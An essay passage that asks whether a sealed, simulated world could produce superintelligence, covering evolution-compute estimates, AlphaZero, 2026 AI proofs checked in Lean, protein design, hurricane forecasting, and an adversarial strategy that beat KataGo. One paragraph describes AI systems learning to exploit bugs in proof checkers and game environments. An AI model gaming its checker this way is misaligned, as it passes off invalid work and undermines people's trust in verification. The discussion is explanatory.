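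The objection is about luck, though, and a simulated Earth would need no more luck than a physical one. Anyone who claims that superintelligence could only arise in the physical world has to explain why evolution would fail in a simulation when it succeeded here. The most serious reason offered so far is that the simulation would take too much computation.

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing all animal brains have done since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that at any time there were about 10^21 animals, each with a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing the equivalent of 10^4 operations per second. The total is

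10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

At her 2020 price of about 10^17 operations per dollar, this would cost 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's economic output. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Rerunning evolution would take 200 trillion times as many. Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, but long before then a single run would probably cost more than anyone could pay.

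Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals and estimated that a year-long run would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Cotra's figure is near the low end of that range. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

### What the surroundings would add

Cotra's estimate covers only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation would also have to calculate the animal's surroundings. He is unsure how detailed the surroundings would have to be, and suggests a range from the video game Minecraft to a planet with a complex atmosphere.

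Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations per second, so running one world for the whole 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 operations. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^41 operations needed for the brains, but the one world would have to hold all 10^21 worms. If every worm had its own world, the worlds would take 50 million times as many operations as the brains, because a worm's brain needs so few. The worlds and the brains would take the same number of operations if 50 million worms shared each world.

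Simulating a realistic atmosphere might add relatively little computation. Sempere mentions a weather-forecasting supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running it for all of evolutionary time would add 6 × 10^32 operations, a tiny fraction of the total. However, global weather models typically divide the air into blocks several kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent the grains of soil a nematode lives among. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so performing even one operation per atom would take a billion times as many operations as Cotra's entire estimate.

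The surroundings could therefore add almost nothing to the computation required, or add so much that the project would be impossible. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, said that an extra 10% would be within the estimate's margin of error, whereas a factor of 10^10 would make the estimate badly wrong.

A simulator could surely leave out most of the atoms. The inside of a rock hardly changes, and one rock is much like another, so the simulator could reuse most of its computation. Simulated animals could also run on electricity, so the chemistry that powers a cell would not have to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom list other inefficiencies of evolution that engineers could avoid: much of natural selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and where most animals die young, a talent for learning hardly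 has time to be useful.

Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether such savings would reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure from 10^41 to 10^31, still 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, while a saving of 15 would bring it below that amount.

They also doubt that copying nature closely is the best way to evolve intelligence. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better and need far fewer resources. But the more that world differed from ours, the less its inhabitants would know about ours when they arrived. The most efficient way to produce a superintelligence could therefore be a bad way to produce one that can do simple physical tasks, such as picking up a cup.

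AI developers have avoided nearly all of this computation by training models on human writing. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 32, about 1/500 of the number used to train Grok 4. Neither figure measures the computation needed to produce intelligence from nothing, because evolution had already shaped the brain, and the people who wrote the training text had already lived in the physical world. A sealed virtual world would have neither an evolved brain nor human writing to start from, and nobody knows whether producing intelligence there would take 10^27 operations or 10^40.

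## What AI has achieved with and without physical experience

Nobody has developed a superintelligence in a world cut off from the physical one, but AI systems with very different amounts of contact with the physical world have become superhuman at several tasks. Comparing these systems can suggest what physical experience contributes but can't isolate it, because, as in an observational study, nobody assigned them to their conditions at random.

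### A program that started with only the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, had the least contact with the world. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but no games played by people. For any position, a neural network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, a search explored 800 continuations, favouring those the network rated highly, and the program tended to play the move the search had explored most. Training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

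AlphaZero began by playing random moves. After four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

A program can become superhuman at chess without any data from the physical world. But chess is an unusually easy case because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, so there is no gap between simulation and reality.

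AlphaZero was also confined to the game it had practised. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but the developers trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling. They wanted to know what good play looks like under the new rules, so their work doesn't show how badly the original network would have done.

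### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is far broader than chess, but a proof doesn't require any measurements either. One of its best-known problems is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The equations can include an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller, and according to Quanta Magazine, this force must also be smooth in the prize version of the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that infinite speeds can occur. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 of the company's AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that it was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

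The theorem is about the equations, not water, so the agents didn't need to know anything about wetness or splashing. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, whereas water consists of molecules, which can't move infinitely fast. People had established by experiment that the equations describe real fluids well under ordinary conditions, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

The Riemann hypothesis has even less to do with anything physical. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that it dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one line. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros outside the well-understood set and found them all on the line, but there are infinitely many, so checking could never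 prove the hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the share of these zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof for all of them that he had found with Claude.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, one that needs no outside force.

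AI systems have had many similar successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. djbinder also found that only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

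AI systems still fail at most of the hard problems people give them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines results that OpenAI released in October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It described 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by the time the paper was written, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

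### Why a computer can check a proof

According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge didn't publish a paper that people could read. He instead released 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. The kernel can do this without information about what prime numbers are for or why anyone would try a particular step.

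*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had already confirmed that its version of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. That check was the only one that depended on human judgement about what the symbols mean. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that version, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

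Checking the proof was also far faster than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one independent checker that checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Epoch AI has a collection of unsolved problems chosen because a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids to search.

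A program that learns from such a checker can make millions of attempts and find out at once which ones worked, much as AlphaZero did from its games. It could also learn to exploit errors in the checker, like the program that found a way to keep the monsters in a learned video game from firing. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that people worried about this in 2026, after AI models had helped uncover a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Lean's developers now encourage people to use several independently written checkers, and Breitner's own checker comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

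A sealed-off mind could send out proofs in Lean and the factors of large numbers, and people could check both without understanding how the mind works.

### Proteins and hurricanes

A protein is a folded chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Many drugs work because a protein binds to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Specialised biology models helped supply the exact amino acid sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, at least one design for each of five targets showed evidence of binding, and about 11% of all the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

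An 11% success rate can be very useful. If each design had that chance independently, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But like a proof with an 11% chance of being right, a design is no use until somebody checks it, and checking it requires making the protein. If OpenAI's models could have predicted which designs would fail, the company could have left those designs out.

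Physicists know the equations for atoms and electrons very well, but solving them exactly for a whole protein in water would take far too much computing, so programs use approximations. An error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the predicted binding strength tenfold. An error that size is smaller than the energy of many single hydrogen bonds, and a protein has hundreds of them. A proof checker uses no such approximations, because the definitions and axioms determine whether a proof is valid. Binding depends instead on the physical protein, which the program only models.

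Weather forecasts depend on the physical world even more directly. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. According to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, up to early September of the 2026 season the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts.

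This weather model has no physical experience of weather, but it learned from an enormous number of measurements. The version that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 learned from a reconstruction of decades of global weather and from records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Meteorologists make such reconstructions by using a physics-based simulation to fill the gaps between observations, and they correct the simulation with observations at every step. The training data was therefore partly simulated but still based on the real atmosphere. Each new forecast also has to start from current measurements by satellites, aircraft and buoys. Even a better model would need these, because past weather and the laws of physics don't determine where a storm is this morning.

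The Navier–Stokes proof and the hurricane forecasts have closely related subjects, because moving air and moving water obey much the same equations. But finding the proof would not have made the agents that found it any better at forecasting storms, and the hurricane model can't prove theorems.

In these cases, AI was most impressive where it needed the physical world least. This may be because a lack of physical experience holds AI back, or because answers are harder to check in physical tasks. A Lean checker can check a proof in seconds, while a protein may take weeks to make and test. Hurricane forecasting helps separate the two explanations, because it is thoroughly physical but decades of storm records supply the right answers. AI does it very well. Robots do badly at loading dishwashers, for which they have had no comparable stock of recorded answers. This suggests that feedback that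 is plentiful and easy to get matters more than whether a task is physical, though three or four fields are too few to be sure.

### Superhuman mathematics and weak perception

By late 2026, the same kind of model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscount steaming coffee mugs in a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call artificial intelligence "strange" and human intelligence "familiar" because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that few people do. In February, before most of the results in mathematics, they wrote that they expected AI to be superhuman in some areas while still struggling with everyday scenes and manual dexterity.

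They see no neutral way to weigh different abilities, so they also see little point in asking whether such a system is above or below human level overall. A model that solves famous problems but can't load a dishwasher would rank far above people or below them, depending on the weights.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids some of this difficulty, because a mind that outperforms people in virtually every domain would rank above them under almost any weights. Current models don't meet it. Failures caused by a clumsy gripper can fairly be excused, since loading a dishwasher arguably isn't a cognitive task, and a chemist who can't use their hands may still be a brilliant chemist. But miscounting the mugs still counts as a failure, because it doesn't involve hands and much of science consists of looking carefully at things.

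Even within mathematics, the models' ability is uneven. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Finding a proof is only part of a mathematician's job, and mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against making too much of a single strange mistake. Nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program confidently mislabels it. Critics take this as proof that the program never understood the category, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people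 can't see.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to overlook a threat to a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games in a perfectly simulated world and still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. So such weaknesses can arise even when a program stays in the world it was trained in, and more physical experience wouldn't necessarily remove them.

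Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably remain better than AI at some things for as long as the two work differently, but this doesn't quite follow. Working differently probably gives AI and people different relative strengths, but an AI system could still improve until even its weakest ability was above the human level. General-purpose models' success rate on one set of physical robot tasks roughly doubled in two months of 2026, so their present weaknesses may not last.

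### The human record behind the results

Claude and OpenAI's models had indirect contact with the physical world through the human writing and pictures they learned from, and their results relied heavily on that material. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Anthropic said Claude's earlier result on the zeros drew on decades of research by mathematicians. GPT-6 presumably learned what it knew about proteins from papers by people who had worked with proteins in laboratories.

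None of these systems learned through a body of its own, so much of what people consider intelligent evidently doesn't require one. This is strong evidence against the version of the physical-only claim that says a mind must itself act in the physical world. It doesn't show that the world was unnecessary, because only AlphaZero and programs like it learned without any record of the world, and each of them could do only one thing.

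The human record may contribute less physical information to mathematics than it seems. Nothing in number theory depends on a measurement, so a mind with no access to the physical world could in principle work out all of it from the axioms. The record mostly supplies methods and a sense of which questions are worth asking. AlphaZero didn't need that, because the rules of chess define winning. Mathematics has no such goal, and almost all of its true statements, such as 7,431 + 2 = 7,433, are pointless.

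Gabriel Poesia and colleagues tried to get around this in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They gave a language model with random weights only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, and a program that checks proofs. The model invented statements and tried to prove them, and the training favoured statements it found difficult but could still prove. It got better at inventing hard problems and at solving them, without any human proofs to copy. Its theorems were elementary, but the model was tiny by the standards of 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how far the method could go.

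If a much larger model reached modern number theory this way, that would be good evidence that a mind can become superhuman at mathematics without data from the physical world.
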